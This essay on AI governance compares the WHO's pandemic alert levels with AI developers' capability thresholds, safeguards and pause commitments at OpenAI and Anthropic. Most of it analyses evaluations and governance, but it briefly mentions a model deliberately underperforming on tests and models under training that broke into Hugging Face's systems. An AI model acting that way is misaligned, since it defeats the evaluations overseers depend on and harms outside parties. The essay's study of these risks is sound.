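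Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration left them paying for millions of doses that few people wanted. Intellectual Property Watch (2010) reported that critics accused the WHO of having removed references to severity from its guidelines in the April update, and that the WHO denied this. Some suspected that vaccine manufacturers were behind the change.

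The WHO asked a committee of outside experts to investigate. Its chairman was Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 swine flu campaign. The committee's preliminary report cleared the WHO of malfeasance, according to *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (Saez, 2011). The committee's final report, *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (WHO, 2011), explained what had gone wrong.

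Governments had spent a decade planning for the avian strain H5N1, which killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. Planners hardly needed a measure of severity, because they assumed that a pandemic would kill huge numbers of people. The only open question was whether the virus would start to spread. The WHO had also described the prospect of severe disease on its website. H1N1, by contrast, spread easily, and the vast majority of patients never needed a hospital. The phases accurately described its spread, but the measures governments had attached to phase 6 suited a much deadlier disease.

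Adding severity to the definition would have been harder than the critics suggested. One early report on hospital patients found that 6.5 per cent became critically ill and 41 per cent of those died, so about 2.7 per cent of all the patients died. But the sickest people go to hospital, and nobody knew how many others had stayed at home with mild symptoms. A threshold based on these figures would have set off a false alarm, and waiting for better figures might have delayed the decision too long for the vaccine manufacturers. Even counting cases soon became too difficult for many countries, and the WHO stopped publishing regular totals on 16 July.

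It would have been better to use different signs for different decisions. International spread was a sensible reason to order vaccine, because production takes months and a mild virus may become more dangerous. Governments could then have waited for evidence of severity before deciding how many people to vaccinate. The committee recommended a simpler set of phases and proper measures of severity. In 2013 the WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones and advised governments to act on their own risk assessments.

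### Declaring an international emergency

The WHO also has a separate alert that is either on or off. Under the International Health Regulations, its director-general may declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an extraordinary event threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. An emergency committee advises the director-general, who makes the decision. According to Neira (2010), in *Pandemic H1N1 2010*, the WHO first used this power on 25 April 2009, before it had raised the pandemic phase.

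A yes-or-no declaration is easy to understand, but it forces people who are partly convinced to choose a side. When the committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members were divided, and it advised against a declaration. It called the choice too restrictive and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. A week later, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency. Outside China, there were then 98 known cases in 18 countries and no deaths.

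The warning came early enough to be useful, but many governments did little with it. They reacted far more strongly on 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, although the word had no legal force under the regulations. By then 114 countries had reported cases. The independent panel that reviewed the international response called February 2020 a lost month. The threshold had worked in the sense that the responsible official announced that it had been crossed, but most governments had not decided what they would do in response.

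In June 2024, member states amended the regulations and added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. The director-general may declare a pandemic emergency if a communicable disease meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
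- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and fair international action that involves the whole of government and society.

This definition avoids the main fault of the 2009 phases. It does not include a death rate, but a disease that is mild in most people would be unlikely to overwhelm hospitals or disrupt trade. In Collier and Lakoff's terms, the drafters chose to measure the danger to vital systems. They also allowed the director-general to act on likely events as well as on those that have already happened. This leaves more room for argument, since "high risk" is not defined by a number. The new tier is also above the old alarm, whereas the committee of January 2020 had wanted one below it.

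### What AI developers measure

AI developers face the same choice between signs that are easy to read and signs that track the danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares four types of threshold.

A **compute threshold** is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies to models above 10²⁶. A developer knows this figure before training begins, and an inspector can check it. But a small model trained with better methods may be more dangerous than a large one, so the threshold is more useful for deciding which models to test than which are safe.

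A **risk threshold** limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, like the limits regulators set in some other industries. It is closest to what the public cares about, but a developer would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. An **outcome threshold** describes a particular catastrophe, and the developer judges how much the model would contribute to it. A **capability threshold** describes something the model can do. The Forum reports that capability thresholds are the most common type for biological dangers, as a compromise that is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than compute.

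OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of its three tracked categories. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it creates a new route.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process itself when connected to equipment |
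| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

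These descriptions are too general for a test alone to show whether a model meets them. OpenAI therefore sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have crossed the real threshold. When a model reaches such a score, the company's Safety Advisory Group can decide that it has crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help. The group makes a "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence, much as an emergency committee does at the WHO. OpenAI relied on such a judgment when it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026.

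Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Without safeguards, a model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company also tests for lower "alert thresholds" to get some warning before a model reaches a critical level. In May 2025, the level for biological and similar weapons applied to a model that could significantly help an actor with few resources, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

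The Forum found that its members' biological thresholds were slight variations on one idea, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. Two parts of this definition remain open.

Every company's threshold uses the word "significantly" or something similar, and none gives a number. The companies also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, whereas Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time. If a company releases a model that is only slightly more helpful than a free one already on the internet, it gives almost no uplift over today's tools. The same could be true of every later model, even if together they made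 a novice ten times more dangerous. Comparing every model with the tools of a fixed year captures that total increase, but eventually shows little about what a company's own release adds.

The Forum reasonably recommends treating a crossed threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or more safeguards, because an attacker with excellent advice still needs materials and a laboratory. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* makes a similar point by contrasting biology with cybersecurity. An AI model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, so the danger appears fairly clearly in tests. A biological attack also requires physical work, so SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, expects uplift to increase gradually, without a single clear line.

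SecureBio also points out that policymakers have yet to decide who may declare that a threshold has been crossed. Its account of Anthropic's Fable model shows what can happen without such a decision. Officials feared that users could get round the model's safeguards, and the US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions. The officials may have been right to worry, but nobody could hold them to a standard of evidence because none had been agreed.

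### How much evidence is enough

A simple calculation shows why a company may reasonably add safeguards to a model that is probably harmless. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. It has a test that raises an alarm for 90 per cent of models with this ability (the test's sensitivity) and clears 80 per cent of those without it (its specificity). For 1,000 models of this kind, the results would be:

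| | Alarm | All-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 models that set off the alarm, 90 (33 per cent) are dangerous. Of the 730 that pass the test, 10 (1.4 per cent) are dangerous. Although the test is fairly good, two in three alarms are false because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones.

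Whether to act also depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 20 times as costly as putting safeguards on a harmless one, and that the safeguards work. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of going without safeguards is 20 × *p*, and the expected cost of adding them needlessly is 1 × (1 − *p*). Adding them is the better choice when

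20*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/21, which is about 5 per cent.

After an alarm, the probability is 33 per cent, so the developer should add the safeguards even though the model is probably harmless. It should also add them if it has not tested the model, since the starting estimate of 10 per cent is above the 5 per cent threshold. Only an all-clear changes the decision, so in practice the developer is testing to find out whether it can safely leave the safeguards off.

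This is why companies say that they "cannot rule out" an ability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model was below the biological threshold, though it had not established that the model had crossed it. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. These decisions make sense if missing a dangerous ability is much worse than adding a needless safeguard, even if an outsider might take the announcements for publicity or excessive caution.

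By the same arithmetic, a test can stop being useful even if the test itself stays the same. Suppose models improve and the starting estimate rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Among 1,000 models, the test now clears 560 harmless ones and misses 30 dangerous ones, so a cleared model has a 5.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. That is just above the limit, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. A drop in sensitivity has a similar effect. If the test catches only 60 per cent of dangerous models, perhaps because testers use poor prompts or a model deliberately does badly, a cleared model has a 5.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, even with the original estimate of 10 per cent.

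The right threshold also depends on the action. Halting development might cost ten times as much as adding a filter, so a miss would cost only twice as much as a needless halt. The developer should then halt if the probability of danger is above one in three, and the probability after an alarm only just reaches that figure. The same test result can therefore easily justify filtering a model's answers but leave it unclear whether to halt development. Using one threshold and one all-or-nothing response would repeat the mistake governments made with phase 6.

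Real developers do not know any of these numbers. Doctors can measure a medical test's sensitivity by trying it on patients known to have the disease, but nobody has a collection of AI models known to be able to help novices start a pandemic. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined Anthropic's first policy as a measuring instrument and doubted whether its safety levels accurately reflected catastrophic risk or whether different evaluators would assign the same ones. She was especially worried about false negatives, in which a company assigns a dangerous model too low a level. A company might also test each model separately and overlook what several could do together.

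A developer may set the cost ratio too low, because it pays for safeguards and loses sales while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses might put the ratio at 5 instead of 20. It would then act only above a probability of 17 per cent, and would release the untested model in the example without safeguards. A framework should therefore state its ratio, even roughly, so that outsiders can dispute it without seeing confidential test results.

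### The zone of ambiguity in biology

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that thresholds set in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the biological tests that staff could run quickly. This put the company in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

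The quick tests mostly measure knowledge, but trials can show what people are able to do with it. In a small trial before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those using the model scored 63 per cent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 per cent. In a later comparison, published in February 2026, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on biological problems that could be solved at a computer.

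Laboratory work gave a different result. From June to August 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and half had only the internet. Over several weeks they attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

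The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the group without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so the models might have lowered a novice's chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

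The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weak evidence about smaller effects, because so few people in either group finished. Reliably detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 5 to 10 per cent would require more than 400 people in each group. Such a doubling could matter a great deal if many people tried. A real attacker might also have more time or choose an easier route.

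A larger trial would make the other problem, delay, worse. Active Site published its results about six months after the participants had finished, and by then developers had released more capable models. Anthropic, which had supported an extensive laboratory trial of its own, also complained that the results were ambiguous and that stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. Quick tests can keep up with new models, but they measure the danger much less directly than laboratory trials do. SecureBio combines several quick tests into an index that has risen steadily, but a company cannot use it to work out how much more a novice would achieve in the laboratory with a model's help.

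The next threshold, in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, will be harder still to test. It covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The company is concerned with a team that has millions of dollars and includes people with recent PhDs, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A realistic trial of that ability would amount to a weapons programme, so developers will have to infer whether a model has it from the parts of the work that are safe to test.

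### The AI research threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that automate AI research, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

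The policy defines a doubling as two years' normal progress in one. If developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined effect is a ninefold increase. Two such years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), which progress at double speed would achieve in one year. This is a much higher standard than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers also have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The policy also requires the baseline to be the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI.

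The company had trouble with this threshold well before it announced a crossing. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report from that month and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample and coarse questions of a staff survey, and said that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

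In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version of the report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

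METR published a broader study on the same day in November, based on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that on the main measure, an index combining many benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration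 to AI.

On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it stated in a filing for its planned share sale that the company had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this decision on forecasts for later models and the overall pace of its progress, not on the measured abilities of its existing models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about a trend.

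There is a good argument for acting on expectation, because a rate of progress becomes visible only after several models have come out, when the research behind them is already finished. The filing acknowledged that much of the evidence came from "lagging indicators" and that the company had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. The WHO's member states included "high risk" in their definition of a pandemic emergency for the same reason. The error calculation also supports acting on expectation. If the best estimate is close to 2 and the uncertainty extends well to both sides, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is far more than 5 per cent, so it hardly matters whether the estimate is 1.97 or 2.01.

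The drawback is that outsiders cannot check an expectation as they can a measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason when the danger is faster development, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of the company and one group of reviewers.

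Even the reviewers disagreed among themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thought the threshold had already been crossed. In this case Anthropic made the more cautious decision anyway. If it had instead announced that it expected no doubling, outsiders would have had just as little evidence to object with. A drafter who allows decisions based on forecasts should therefore also require the company to publish the forecast, or at least show it to a reviewer who can report whether it came true.

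### When nobody knows where the line is

Uncertainty about a threshold also makes it harder for parties to cooperate. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed this in experiments about climate change, published in 2012. They put students into groups of ten and gave each student twenty chips, half worth 10 cents and half worth €1. The students could keep their chips or put them into a common pool. If the pool was too small, a "catastrophe" cost every member €15.

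Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. If nine members gave 15 chips each, the tenth could prevent the catastrophe by doing the same. That would cost €6 (ten cheap chips and five expensive ones) and save €15, so contributing was in that player's own interest. Most of these groups avoided the catastrophe.

Other groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Each chip above 100 reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the player who gave it and €1.50 to the whole group. Players therefore had reason to give their cheap chips but not their €1 chips, even though the group would have gained from both. Cooperation collapsed, and catastrophe became almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In a later experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and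 Dannenberg narrowed the range and found that cooperation recovered only when the uncertainty was quite small.

AI developers are in a similar position if nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous. A company that delays a release takes the whole loss itself, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the reduced danger. Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but concluded in February 2026 that its own uncertainty made its case weak. It then stopped promising to follow its strictest recommendations even if other companies did not. This example illustrates the mechanism but does not test it, because other causes also contributed, including a political climate that favoured growth and competition.

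The experiments apply only partly to AI. The students played for small sums in a game whose rules they could not change, and everyone's contributions counted equally towards one total. With AI, a single careless developer might cause a catastrophe however cautious the others were, which makes cooperation even harder. But there are only a few leading developers, they deal with each other repeatedly, and governments can compel them to act.

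People can also set a threshold by law or agreement, which the students could not do because the threshold in their game was a fact of nature. Drivers do not know the exact speed at which a road becomes dangerous, but they can all obey a limit of 80 kilometres an hour, and the police can measure their speed. Developers could similarly agree on an amount of training compute or a score on a shared test, even if the danger begins somewhat above or below it. Such a rule would sometimes stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, but each company could see whether the others were following it. They cannot see this when each company makes its own holistic judgement from private evidence.

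## Tying safeguards and pauses to thresholds

A threshold is useful only if somebody acts when it is crossed, as the response to the WHO's early alarm about COVID-19 showed. Before testing a model, an AI developer therefore has to settle who decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, which safeguards must follow, what evidence would show that they work, and what happens if they are not ready. The last commitment is the hardest to keep because it usually means delaying a product while competitors sell theirs.

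### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI staff compile the test results for each new frontier model in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works, and the risk that remains.

To show that malicious users are not a serious danger, staff can make one or more of three arguments: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would catch them before they did unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. They might support the first by measuring how much effort expert attackers need to get past the safeguards. If the concern is that the model might cause harm on its own initiative, staff might show, for example, that it reliably follows instructions or has no access to the tools it would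 need.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing either the safeguards or the terms of release. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, because it could do harm while still inside the company. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level, it is supposed to "halt further development".

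The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no figure for what counts as sufficient. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the company does not specify how sure it has to be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because a model fails under OpenAI's wording only if the company judges its own safeguards inadequate. Anthropic's 2023 policy, by contrast, included an expert test that a model could clearly fail.

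Anthropic now bases its decisions on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the company's released models and some internal ones, and explains why their benefits justify the risks. The board oversees these decisions along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors.

| | OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Anthropic, policy of July 2026 |
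|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | Staff write the reports, and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | Staff experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |
| What the board does | Oversees decisions and can reverse them | Learns of most decisions afterwards; the board and the Trust must both approve if the case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose |
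| When outsiders review the case | When OpenAI thinks it necessary and a suitable reviewer is available | When the Trust asks, or when Anthropic heavily redacts a report on a model that has crossed its AI research threshold |
| Who changes the rules | The chief executive or a delegate, after a recommendation from the group | The board, after consulting the Trust |

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic make or share the final decision, although they are also responsible for their companies' revenue. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without them. The WHO's director-general also decides on a committee's advice, but the WHO does not lose sales by declaring an emergency. Anthropic's Trust comes closest to the independence that American reformers gave the Federal Reserve in 1935, but its approval is required only in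 special cases.

A decision body also needs people to do the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

### Anthropic activates its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first had to apply its stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold. The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Trusted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and better protected the model's weights.

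In February 2026, Anthropic credited the policy with bringing about these safeguards, because staff had to treat them as a requirement for launching a model. Anthropic was judging its own work, but the claim is believable because a product launch gives everyone involved a reason to finish. Anthropic also found the cost reasonable, and some other companies have since added similar classifiers against biological weapons.

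Two other parts of the policy changed shortly before they would have applied. One was a version of Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped it on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, rather than only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a single trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) than from an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it in the same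 month that it had to meet the standard, so outsiders could not tell whether it had changed its mind about the danger or had run out of time.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a new level and the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 the company published a rewritten policy without that commitment.

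Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND, for example, said that its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would likely require government help. Anthropic considered making its later levels easy to meet, but concluded that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. The ambiguous biological tests and the political climate had also weakened its case for joint action.

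*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes another argument for the change. Because crossing a threshold could force an expensive pause, Anthropic had an incentive to find that its models had not crossed it. A company that can admit to a high risk without having to stop may report the risk more honestly. But the admission then has much smaller consequences for the company, which may do nothing beyond admitting the risk.

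The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will maintain safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, but security against theft by states is now a recommendation. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades its own progress. One goal is to find more ways around its safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic does not regard these goals as binding.

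Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to keep himself from steering towards the Sirens. He thought the company had never really been bound, because it could always revise the policy, and the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

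Karnofsky's description fits the October 2024 version of the policy much better than the 2023 version. As Williams and Freund point out, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency. The 2024 version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to regulate.

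Critics accused Anthropic of making the commitment sound firmer than it was. The company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but put the main exception in a footnote. Many people thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. The complaint is serious even if the company never broke the letter of its policy, because a public promise is meant to let other people plan around it, and few of them would have taken the exception into account.

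Williams and Freund share some of this concern but came to view the rewrite more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports.

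Anthropic published four more versions by July 2026, none of which restored the commitment to pause. In April it added that it might pause even in situations the policy does not cover, and it let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The July version requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public report. It also requires that at least 200 employees receive the complete report, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance had to receive it.

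### The incentive to continue

A simple example shows the problem Anthropic described. Suppose companies A and B have not finished the safeguards they need, and each can pause or continue. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a company values, including profit, influence and its own safety.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
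| **A continues** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B pauses, A gets 10 by continuing and 8 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 5 by continuing and 2 by pausing. Continuing is better for A whatever B does, and likewise for B. So both continue and get 5 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had paused. If A keeps a promise to pause unconditionally, B continues, and A gets 2 while B gets 10.

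Now suppose that a company loses 4 whenever it continues without the safeguards.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 6 |
| **A continues** | A gets 6, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Pausing is now better in both cases, by 8 to 6 and by 2 to 1. Any penalty above 3 has this effect. With a penalty between 2 and 3, each company would pause if it expected the other to pause and continue if it expected the other to continue, so reliable information about the other company would be very valuable. The penalty must also be larger if companies can evade it. If an inspector catches only half of all violations, the penalty must be 8 to average 4 per violation.

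A company that breaks a public promise loses trust, which acts as a small penalty. Anthropic removed this penalty for not pausing when it dropped its commitment to pause. A law could impose a larger one, which is part of the case for a halt required by law.

The companies could also solve the problem without a penalty if A could convince B that A would copy B's choice. B would then choose between 8 (both pause) and 5 (both continue), and would pause. This is the best argument for making a promise depend on a competitor's behaviour, but each company would need a way to check what the other was doing.

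The result depends on the payoffs. If a race is so dangerous that each company gets only 1 when both continue, then A should pause when B continues, since 2 is better than 1. Anthropic's argument therefore requires both that competitors exist and that joining the race is less harmful than leaving it to others, and people disagree about the second condition. The example also includes only the two companies, although most victims of a catastrophe would be other people.

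### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

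The reasoning is that refusing to provide dangerous help prevents little harm if anyone can already get it elsewhere. But a competitor's release also makes the condition about overall risk easier to meet, because any one company adds less to the danger when the available alternatives are worse. Several companies could each reason this way and relax their safeguards until all were only slightly better than the least careful developer. A second unguarded model also gives an attacker another chance if the first refuses, makes a mistake or goes offline.

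OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra. Competitors may affect its decisions even without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge invoking the clause, but it does not have to acknowledge that competitors influenced the group's ordinary judgement. A drafter who wants outsiders to notice when competition has lowered a standard should require disclosure in both cases.

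Anthropic's policy now starts with a less strict set of unconditional promises and adds stricter ones in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the policy's AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
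| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the situation that led to the rewrite, where a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, but it would "strongly consider" doing so. The board and the Trust would have to approve a decision to continue that relied heavily on the competitor's behaviour.

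These promises became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold. The first two apply only if the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. That evidence will be hard to get because developers keep most of their safety work confidential, and Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in.

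### Astra and the partial pause

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

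According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to slow down because of what its own model could do. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution".

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework, which called for it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. OpenAI could argue that the new security rules specified those safeguards, so it had to stop only the work that didn't meet them. But it had not published a Critical standard beforehand to compare the new rules with. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

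Part of the slowdown came instead from a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. OpenAI had stopped this training on its latest models after models it was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the company used the pause to strengthen its internal safeguards, including monitoring and the isolation of its test environments.

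*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for OpenAI's caution. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet the new rules.

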